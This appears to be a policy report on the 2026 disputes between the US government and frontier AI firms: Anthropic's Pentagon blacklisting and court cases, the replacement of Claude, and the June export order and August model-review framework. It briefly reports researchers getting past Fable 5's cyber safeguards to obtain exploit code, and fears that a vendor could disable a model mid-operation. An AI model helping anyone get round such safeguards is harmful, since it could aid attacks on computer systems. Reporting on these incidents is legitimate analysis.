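The best public figures for Anthropic's government business come from its lawsuit over the designation. The company's head of public sector told the court in March that it had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026, and that it would lose more than $150 million tied to existing and expected Pentagon contracts (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). The table compares those figures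 with two company-wide measures. The $30 billion figure comes from Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* and must be an annual rate, since actual revenue for the half-year was much lower.

| Expected government revenue | Share of a $30 billion annual rate | Share of about $50 billion for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All public-sector customers, $500 million | 1.7% | 1.0% |
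| Pentagon alone, $150 million | 0.5% | 0.3% |

These shares are rough, because the government figures are minimums and date from before the exclusion took full effect. The other companies' Pentagon awards are also small relative to their sales. The $200 million ceiling would be about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, reportedly roughly $13 billion, and less than 0.1% of a year's revenue at Google's parent company, though both have other government business. SpaceX is the exception, since it sold launches and satellite services to the government long before it took over xAI.

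The small shares weaken one part of the case that the government keeps the upper hand, because a company that gets 1% of its revenue from a customer can afford to lose that customer. But Anthropic's executives argued in court that the real damage would come from losing other customers. Its finance chief said that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," partly because defense contractors might drop Claude. Its commercial chief described worried inquiries from more than 100 business customers. Its lawyer went further at a hearing, saying that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel contracts, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center*.

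Anthropic had reason to describe the harm from its exclusion as severe when it asked judges to stop it, and reason to play down that harm to customers. Days before the court filings, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected (Amodei, 2026). The company's rapid later growth suggests that the exclusion did not cripple it, though it might have grown faster otherwise. The government's power over companies like Anthropic seems to come mainly from its laws and much less from its spending.

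### When one company refuses

A government that can buy AI from another supplier may not need to punish a company that resists its demands. Rozenshtein made this argument in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), published on the legal website Lawfare a week before the Pentagon designated Anthropic. If the company held firm, he wrote, "the government will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else." He argued that Congress should set limits on military AI because a company's limits stop applying when the government changes suppliers.

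Events soon supported him. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. Competitors were willing to step in, although the Pentagon allowed six months for the transition, Lawfare reported.

Rozenshtein was writing about limits on how the military uses AI, but his reasoning also applies to regulation. A company would probably not give up its government contracts to protest a testing rule, because competitors would take the contracts and the rule would stay in place.

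The companies would be more dangerous if they acted together, and antitrust law discourages that. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients at public expense refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The criminal courts came close to breaking down, and the city gave in within two weeks. The Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). AI companies that agreed to stop serving the government until it dropped a safety rule would risk the same ruling. Still, the lawyers got their raise years before they lost the case. Antitrust law also allows companies to lobby together, and it generally doesn't stop them from making similar decisions separately.

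The government's powers to compel, exclude and replace suppliers protect officials from threats by those suppliers, but they do not reduce the government's own loss when a rule delays every company's next model.

### Buying as a way to make rules

Government purchases may also influence how companies build AI. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company and a German reserve officer, argues this in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). Developers choose training data, testing methods and forms of human oversight early, and changing them later is expensive. A buyer can affect those choices by announcing its requirements before awarding a contract, while a regulator that steps in afterwards may struggle to reverse them.

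Allenhöfer suggests two kinds of requirements. A product that violates the laws of war would be disqualified, while products that are easier to audit or explain would score extra points. The contract could also require the company to accept new reviews whenever an update substantially changed the system. If several large governments asked for similar things, manufacturers might find it cheaper to build every product to the same standard.

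Something similar happened with ordinary computers in 1993, when President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy machines that met the new Energy Star standard for saving electricity. Most manufacturers adopted the standard for their whole range, so private buyers got more efficient machines too.

The US government already sets conditions on AI purchases. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues many of them as memoranda to agencies:

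- In M-25-21, from April 2025, OMB told agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people, and to stop using systems that don't meet its minimum practices.
- In M-25-22, issued the same day, it told them to seek contract terms that make switching suppliers easier, and to stop vendors from training public models on nonpublic government data without consent.
- In M-26-04, from December 2025, it told them to require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to obtain documentation from vendors.

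The April memoranda exempt national security systems, so they do not cover the military's most sensitive uses. In early 2026, GSA proposed a clause for civilian purchases. It would require vendors to allow any lawful government use and would forbid AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own "discretionary policies," Tillipman reports.

Whether such conditions reach a company's other customers depends on what they require. A condition on a model's answers may affect only the government's version, because companies can build separate ones. Anthropic, for example, says it was the first company to provide custom models for national security customers. Conditions on the company itself are harder to limit to government work. If a government required its suppliers to protect their model weights from theft, the same protection would probably cover the models they sell to everyone.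 But none of the OMB conditions would require a company to delay or withhold a dangerous model, and companies get so little of their revenue from government that they could refuse one that did.

### What contracts cannot do

Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and thinks it is badly suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Unlike a law, a contract binds only those who sign it. Even a perfect contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon would place no duties on a competitor, and it might not govern an OpenAI model that reached the military inside another company's product.

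Contracts are also hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's February agreement permitted any lawful use and referred to existing laws on surveillance and weapons. After a public backlash, Altman announced an amendment on social media, stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman points out that "intentionally" could allow surveillance that is a by-product of some other task. Without the full text, outsiders could not tell how the parties would settle such a question.

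If the government breached the terms, the company would have little recourse. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. The "other transactions" that the Pentagon uses for frontier AI offer only the remedies the parties negotiated. The company could end the agreement, but by then the government would already have used the system in the disputed way. OpenAI says it can block forbidden uses through technical controls it operates. Tillipman thinks these controls may be the most meaningful protection, but it is unclear whether they or the promise to allow any lawful use would take precedence if the two conflicted.

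Her objection about democracy is harder to answer, because the public has no formal say in the terms. A defense secretary and a chief executive can settle them in a few days, and their successors can change them just as quickly.

The best reply is that contracts do not have to work this way. Allenhöfer presents them as a supplement to legislation, useful while binding rules are missing and later for technical details that a general law can't cover. Congress can also write the conditions itself. It already does so for weapons and intelligence gathering, and Rozenshtein notes that it could specify which AI systems the military may buy and what companies must build into them. Those conditions would have democratic authority and survive a change of defense secretary. Congress could also require audits and publish the unclassified terms.

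That reply answers much of the objection about accountability, but purchasing conditions still wouldn't apply to a developer that sells nothing to the government. Such a company could release a dangerous model to the public, and only a general law would cover it, so the government's influence as a buyer can support safety rules but can't replace them.

### Power used to remove limits

In 2026 the Pentagon mostly used its power over AI companies to loosen limits, although a government that can compel, exclude and shut down these companies seems well placed to make them safer. In January, Hegseth ordered that all of the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment,"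 meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend. The threat to use the Defense Production Act followed from that policy.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, call the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history, from an administration that had promised less regulation. They say it was an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its safety features. Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon more likely just wanted the contract restrictions removed. On either reading, an official was threatening to reduce the limits on Anthropic's AI with the same law that Biden had used to make companies report their safety tests.

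The Pentagon had a serious argument when its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of military decisions. Rozenshtein, who thought the threatened designation was disproportionate, agreed that Lockheed Martin should not sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. A chief executive who imposes a limit can also drop it, so removing a company's restriction does not always make people less safe. But Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about ordinary safety, because the company said its models were not reliable enough to act without a human.

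In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Froman describes a larger bargain in which the government regulated AI companies lightly so that they would build the world's best systems, and expected to use those systems on its own terms. Such a government could be very demanding about its access to the systems and still require little of the companies on public safety.

Reliance on AI explains part of this, because the Pentagon would have no reason to demand unlimited use of a model it did not want to use. The government has also done little to limit what companies release to the public, but a dislike of regulation could explain that as well as reliance could. The June export restrictions are a partial exception, because they took models away from customers. The fights of 2026 therefore show that the government has plenty of bargaining power, but they provide much less evidence about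 whether it is willing to use that power for safety.

### Where the two camps disagree

Both camps can accept most of these facts. They disagree on four questions:

- How costly is it to switch suppliers? A threat to withdraw is nearly empty if the government can replace a frontier model in weeks with little loss.
- Has reliance changed which rules get made, or would officials have made the same choices anyway? If they cited their own agencies' needs when they dropped a rule, that would be evidence that reliance mattered.
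- Did governments go easy on suppliers in older industries? Defense contractors, cloud providers and banks have all become hard to replace. If regulators often chose not to apply penalties that the law allowed, and gave the supplier's importance as the reason, AI companies could expect similar forbearance. If regulators punished those firms anyway, reliance matters less.
- Can a separate regulator escape the buyer's interests? Even one that uses no frontier models may answer to the same president as the military, and may have to ask the military how dangerous a model is.

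## The Pentagon's removal of Claude as a test of switching

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's Claude while using it in a war. Officials ordered the removal in March and said in October that it was complete. The episode is the best public evidence of how long a government needs to change frontier AI suppliers, although the Pentagon and Anthropic both had reasons to slant their accounts.

### From the January directive to the removal order

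US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It became the first frontier model on classified networks through partnerships with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic was at first the only AI company on those networks, The New York Times noted in *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (Barnes, 2026).

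The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. Neither side disputed its facts, but many come from sworn statements by Anthropic staff that the government did not rebut.

Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare," in which weapons attack targets without human intervention. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Hegseth's "any lawful use" directive of January 9 then made the Pentagon's position official policy.

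Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged drafts by email through the winter, and Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would have no reason to compel the supply of a product it considered too dangerous to use.

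Hegseth had alternatives to Anthropic. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that three rival labs were already negotiating their own terms with the Pentagon. But their models were not yet doing Claude's work on classified networks, so the Pentagon could find another supplier much sooner than it could get a working replacement for Claude.

Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, but he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation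 and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates that order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals court opinion, gives March 6.

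Even then, the two sides were close to a deal. On March 4 Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that some officials privately wanted an agreement because they believed Anthropic was a big reason the United States was 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defense.

### What each side wanted

Anthropic doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

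The Pentagon wanted only the law and the military chain of command to limit how the armed forces used a tool. In a four-page memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation, and he objected to what he called an "approval role." According to his later account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have required an officer to ask the company for permission during an attack.

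Michael told Pirate Wires, as an example, that Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, might have 90 seconds to identify and shoot down an incoming missile from orbit, which leaves no time for a human to aim and fire. He said Anthropic was amenable on that point. If so, the dispute was more about who would decide the next hard case than about missile defense.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a court brief supporting the government, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but if it reserves control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on, commanders can't be sure what they have bought.

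Hegseth wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage" by technology companies, which sounds like an accusation of hold-up. But the two limits were in Anthropic's terms from the start, and the Pentagon asked to change them. Anthropic used its position to keep its existing terms, which had come to matter more because the Pentagon was using Claude more.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The older law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. That case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who granted a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27.

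Lin held that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that they had denied the company the notice and hearing it was due, and that it did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It had also backed away from Michael's warning about backdoors, because the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

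Lin based much of her reasoning on the government's conduct. Officials had threatened to use a law meant for essential suppliers to compel the company's services, had kept negotiating after the designation, and were discussing new work with it. She did not think people who feared sabotage would behave that way. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whatever AI vendor it liked.

Government lawyers had also retreated from Hegseth's broad ban on contractors. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Contractors could even use it as a general tool to write software for military systems, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

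The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can hear challenges to its use. In April a panel of that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The military's need for AI therefore strengthened its legal position against an AI supplier.

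On September 25 the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law's list of dangers includes sabotage but ends with the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate," and the judges disagreed about what that covers. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to include skillfully controlling something, even without a bad motive. On this reading, the designation depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Katsas also called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

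Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority's reading would apply to any contractor willing to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares that worry.

The rulings differ partly because they rest on different laws, and partly because the appeals judges deferred more to the military. Lin's ruling cannot undo a designation under the 2018 law, so the exclusion remained in force after both decisions. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security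 officials filed a brief supporting the request. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would take the case, noting that it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive branch since 2018.

### How long the removal took

Civilian agencies moved quickly. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform on the day of Trump's order, and the federal personnel office blocked access immediately. By the end of the following week, the Treasury no longer offered Anthropic's models. The health department told staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives," so some officials were apparently learning how much they relied on Claude only after being ordered to stop using it.

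Blocking a tool is easier than replacing it, and the court documents contain little about how civilian work suffered. Still, agencies evidently thought they could manage without Claude for a while, as one would expect of a tool that makes office work more convenient.

The military did not try to stop using Claude immediately. Claude had already helped in the operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026), and commanders were still using it extensively in the war with Iran in late March. On June 8, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

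Michael gave the clearest progress report on September 10, more than a week after the 180 days ran out. According to Vincent, Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved, that Palantir's Maven had switched "months ago," and that the rest would follow by the end of September. He called the transition "great." He objected to relying on any single model because its developer might fall behind competitors.

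According to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, so he had an interest in saying so. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, because the Pentagon had little reason to keep upgrading a model it was removing. But if users did prefer the replacements, the Pentagon lost little performance by switching, at least on Maven.

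The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had confirmed it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Spanish version in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). But several sources told the BBC that the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to a summary on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). The summary also cites a former defense official who said that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing them hurts.

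The BBC's sources contradict Michael only if they were referring to Maven itself. If Maven had moved by the summer, the remaining 10% of classified work could have included other systems that supported the war. Both accounts put the end of the removal about a month after the deadline.

Contractors may need more time. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest ones to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them they could disregard the instruction for now, The New York Times reported in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. The Air Force may have found the job too hard, or government lawyers may have worried because the demand went further than their statements in court. Either way,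 the October announcement that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude does not establish that its contractors had stopped too.

### The exception for Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, was allowed to keep using Anthropic's Mythos after the ban, even though it is part of the Defense Department. According to The New York Times, senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without the model. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks.

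Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, more than a month after the designation. This timing makes the exception more significant because the NSA was starting to use a new product from a company its own department had labeled a security risk, not struggling to remove an old one. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, NASA had also begun deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to do the same. Anthropic encouraged this by briefing officials and committing free resources to national security customers.

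A recently departed senior official told the Times that shutting off Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament," a phrase the Pentagon's AI chief later used to argue against slowing AI development. The NSA got an exception even though Hegseth had called his decision on Anthropic "final," which shows that this argument can prevail within the government when officials think a model has no substitute.

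### Estimating the replacement time

In the bargaining model described earlier, T is the number of months a government needs to find and install a replacement. The removal of Claude gives several values for T, counted from Trump's order of February 27.

| Use | Evidence | Estimated replacement time |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian office tools | Several agencies blocked Claude within about a week | Days to stop; time to replace unclear |
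| Maven | Rival models still in testing in June; switched "months ago" by September 10 | About three to five months |
| Classified work overall | 90% moved by September 10; all by early October | Six to seven months |
| NSA's cyber work with Mythos | Still exempt from the ban in August | No known replacement |

The estimate for Maven is the roughest. It assumes that Maven was among the systems still without a replacement in early June, and that "months ago" means at least two months.

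About seven months is a reasonable estimate of how long a military that starts with one model on its classified networks would need to replace it everywhere. With the invented numbers used earlier, seven months gives an expected loss of 70 against a benefit of 100, so the official would still impose a rule that caused the government no other loss. If the rule also delayed the government's own new models, at a loss of 50, the total would be 120 and the official would drop it. With Maven's figure of roughly four months, the total would be 90 and the official would impose the rule. The evidence is therefore not precise enough to show whether the official would impose rules that cause moderate additional losses.

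The seven months could overstate how long a switch would take in an emergency. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of about six months and could keep using Claude until then, so it had no need to hurry. A supplier's sudden exit would push officials to take shortcuts they did not take in 2026.

However, Anthropic had offered to help with the move, and Claude kept working while engineers installed its replacements. A company that left in anger might not help. The removal provides some evidence about T but almost none about L, the monthly loss from going without the service, because the Pentagon did not have to go without it.

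The technical evidence in Lin's case suggests that L might start low. Once Anthropic's model is running on military systems, the company cannot switch it off or change it. If Anthropic had withdrawn, commanders would still have had a working copy of Claude, though they might have had to fight over their legal right to use it. They would have lost access to later models, so the damage would have grown as their copy became outdated. This may not be true of every product the government uses, especially those that run on a supplier's own servers.

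The next replacement should be quicker, because the Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks. An official told the Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, though updating an existing supplier's model is easier than changing suppliers. Michael said that ChatGPT and Grok suit different missions. If units build their work around whichever model suits them best, the Pentagon could become dependent again, with each mission relying on a single model.

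### From contract terms to safety rules

The government punished the company that had supplied its first frontier model on classified networks, during a war in which commanders were using that model. It accepted months of work and some military risk to get its way. Hegseth's decision to act is evidence against the claim that dependence leaves officials helpless against a supplier.

The Pentagon's interest in using AI helps explain why it confronted Anthropic. Hegseth wanted to do more with AI and believed that the company's terms stood in the way. If a rule delayed new models, the same interest would be a reason to avoid a confrontation.

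Hegseth could also point to other vendors. The companies that signed classified agreements in May accepted "any lawful use," the standard that Anthropic had resisted. Under an industry-wide safety rule, he would have no such alternative. The NSA's use of Mythos is closer to that situation, and there officials made an exception to their own ban. Such exceptions would matter a great deal for safety, because the model with no substitute is likely to be the most capable one and may also be the one that most needs a rule. The export controls of June 2026 temporarily limited who could use Mythos but did not require the NSA to give it up.

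Politics may partly explain the government's resolve. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company, and Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei wrote that the company was out of favor partly because it supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. Amodei was not neutral, but Lin's finding is consistent with his account. An administration that was willing to replace a critic might not go to the same trouble to discipline a supplier it liked.

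The appeals court's decision could affect future disputes over safety rules because the majority read "deny" to mean simply declining to grant or allow something. If the ruling stands, a company that threatened to withhold its model over a testing requirement might qualify as a supply chain risk and could lose work with military contractors as well as with the Pentagon. That would make such threats less likely. But Anthropic was excluded for keeping limits of its own, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask for any.

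## Whether the United States has imposed safety rules on its own suppliers

The federal government has publicly ordered an AI supplier to restrict a model once, in June 2026. The order applied to Anthropic and lasted 18 days. The administration's other safety arrangements with the frontier companies are voluntary, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test, delay or withhold a frontier model. California and New York have passed their own laws, which mainly require disclosure.

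### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter directing it to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

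The directive left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched the models off for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Outlook Business reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the federal government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

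Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same code, including its older, less capable Haiku 4.5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding. A source close to the company replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable down.

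Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported that a China-linked group had accessed the model. An export control makes more sense as a response to concerns about China than to a flaw in Fable's safeguards, which an American hacker could have exploited as easily as a foreign one.

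A published government evaluation might have settled the technical dispute. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its safeguards and found them extremely strong, but this is the company's summary of its own regulator's work. Administration officials had reportedly told CAISI a few days after June 2 to stop publishing its evaluations.

### What government users lost

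The shutdown also affected government users. Some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of its sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

The model mattered to at least part of the agency. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later disputed this, saying Warner had misunderstood a controlled test of internal networks. In both accounts, the NSA had been using the model to look for weaknesses in government systems. Its testers reportedly lost access to it.

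The loss was limited, however. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the directive did not affect the older versions of Claude that the Pentagon was still replacing. Two security companies told Bloomberg that they had kept the earlier Mythos Preview. Officials may not have expected agencies to lose anything, since the directive was aimed at foreigners. The episode therefore shows that the administration would accept some disruption to its own work to restrict a supplier, but not that it would accept a large one.

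The episode also provides some evidence about threats. Anthropic had just lost its flagship product, and the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic called the order unjustified but complied, and sent senior technical staff to Washington to negotiate.

### How the government lifted the order

The government relaxed the order in two steps, and some of its own agencies were among the first to regain access. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. He kept the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The public had to wait until July 1 for Fable.

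Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms in his letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

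Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The order therefore changed the product, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the department's concern about foreign nationals, the legal focus of the order.

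Anthropic made further commitments in its own announcement, saying it would give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government evaluators, create teams for "shared government priorities" and provide computing power for government research. Evaluators would learn more about the models, but they would also rely more on the company whose work they were checking.

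At about the same time, the government treated OpenAI more mildly than Anthropic, which it ordered to restrict a product already on the market. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back a full launch of GPT-5.6, and the company released it on June 26 to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI was by then one of the Pentagon's frontier suppliers on classified networks and had no comparable feud with the administration, so the government was willing to slow down even a supplier it was on good terms with.

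Both companies objected to this case-by-case approach. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default." Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with clear and fair procedures. Companies have an interest in procedures that make blocking harder, but they are right that a developer could not tell from the June order which kinds of flaw would lead to another order.

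### The August review of new models

The administration had started to set up a regular process before it acted against Anthropic. In May 2026, CAISI announced voluntary agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had updated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Trump was due to sign an executive order on further reviews on May 21 but refused a few hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

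Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. It cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order also expressly disclaims any power to require a license or advance approval for AI models. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to decide which models the reviews would cover.

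White House officials presented the resulting framework to companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, on August 4. The companies agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported, but the administration does not plan to publish it. The best public description comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), published that day:

- It covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
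- Officials from several parts of the administration may examine a model for up to 30 days before release. The model must stay in a secure environment, with a log of everyone who uses it.
- It exempts open models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run them.

Much remains secret, including the threshold for coverage and the "trusted partners" who may use a model early. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the tests more realistic but leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

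The exemption for open models weakens the reviews, because testing before release is especially valuable for models whose weights cannot be recalled once they are public. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told the companies that they might extend the framework to open models. Even if they do, a voluntary American scheme would do little about the leading Chinese open models.

Dependence is a poor explanation for this exemption. The Pentagon's main frontier suppliers sell closed models, so the government put the burden of review on the companies it relies on and exempted many that it doesn't. If officials had mainly wanted to protect their suppliers, they would have exempted those companies instead.

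Government purchasing may also give the framework some of its force. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source as saying that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces." *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that companies were also offering ideas to keep their federal contracts going. This suggests that companies feared losing federal business at least as much as officials feared losing them as suppliers. But without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether companies have accepted real limits on what they release or have mainly given agencies an early look at useful products.

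### Federal law and the push against state rules

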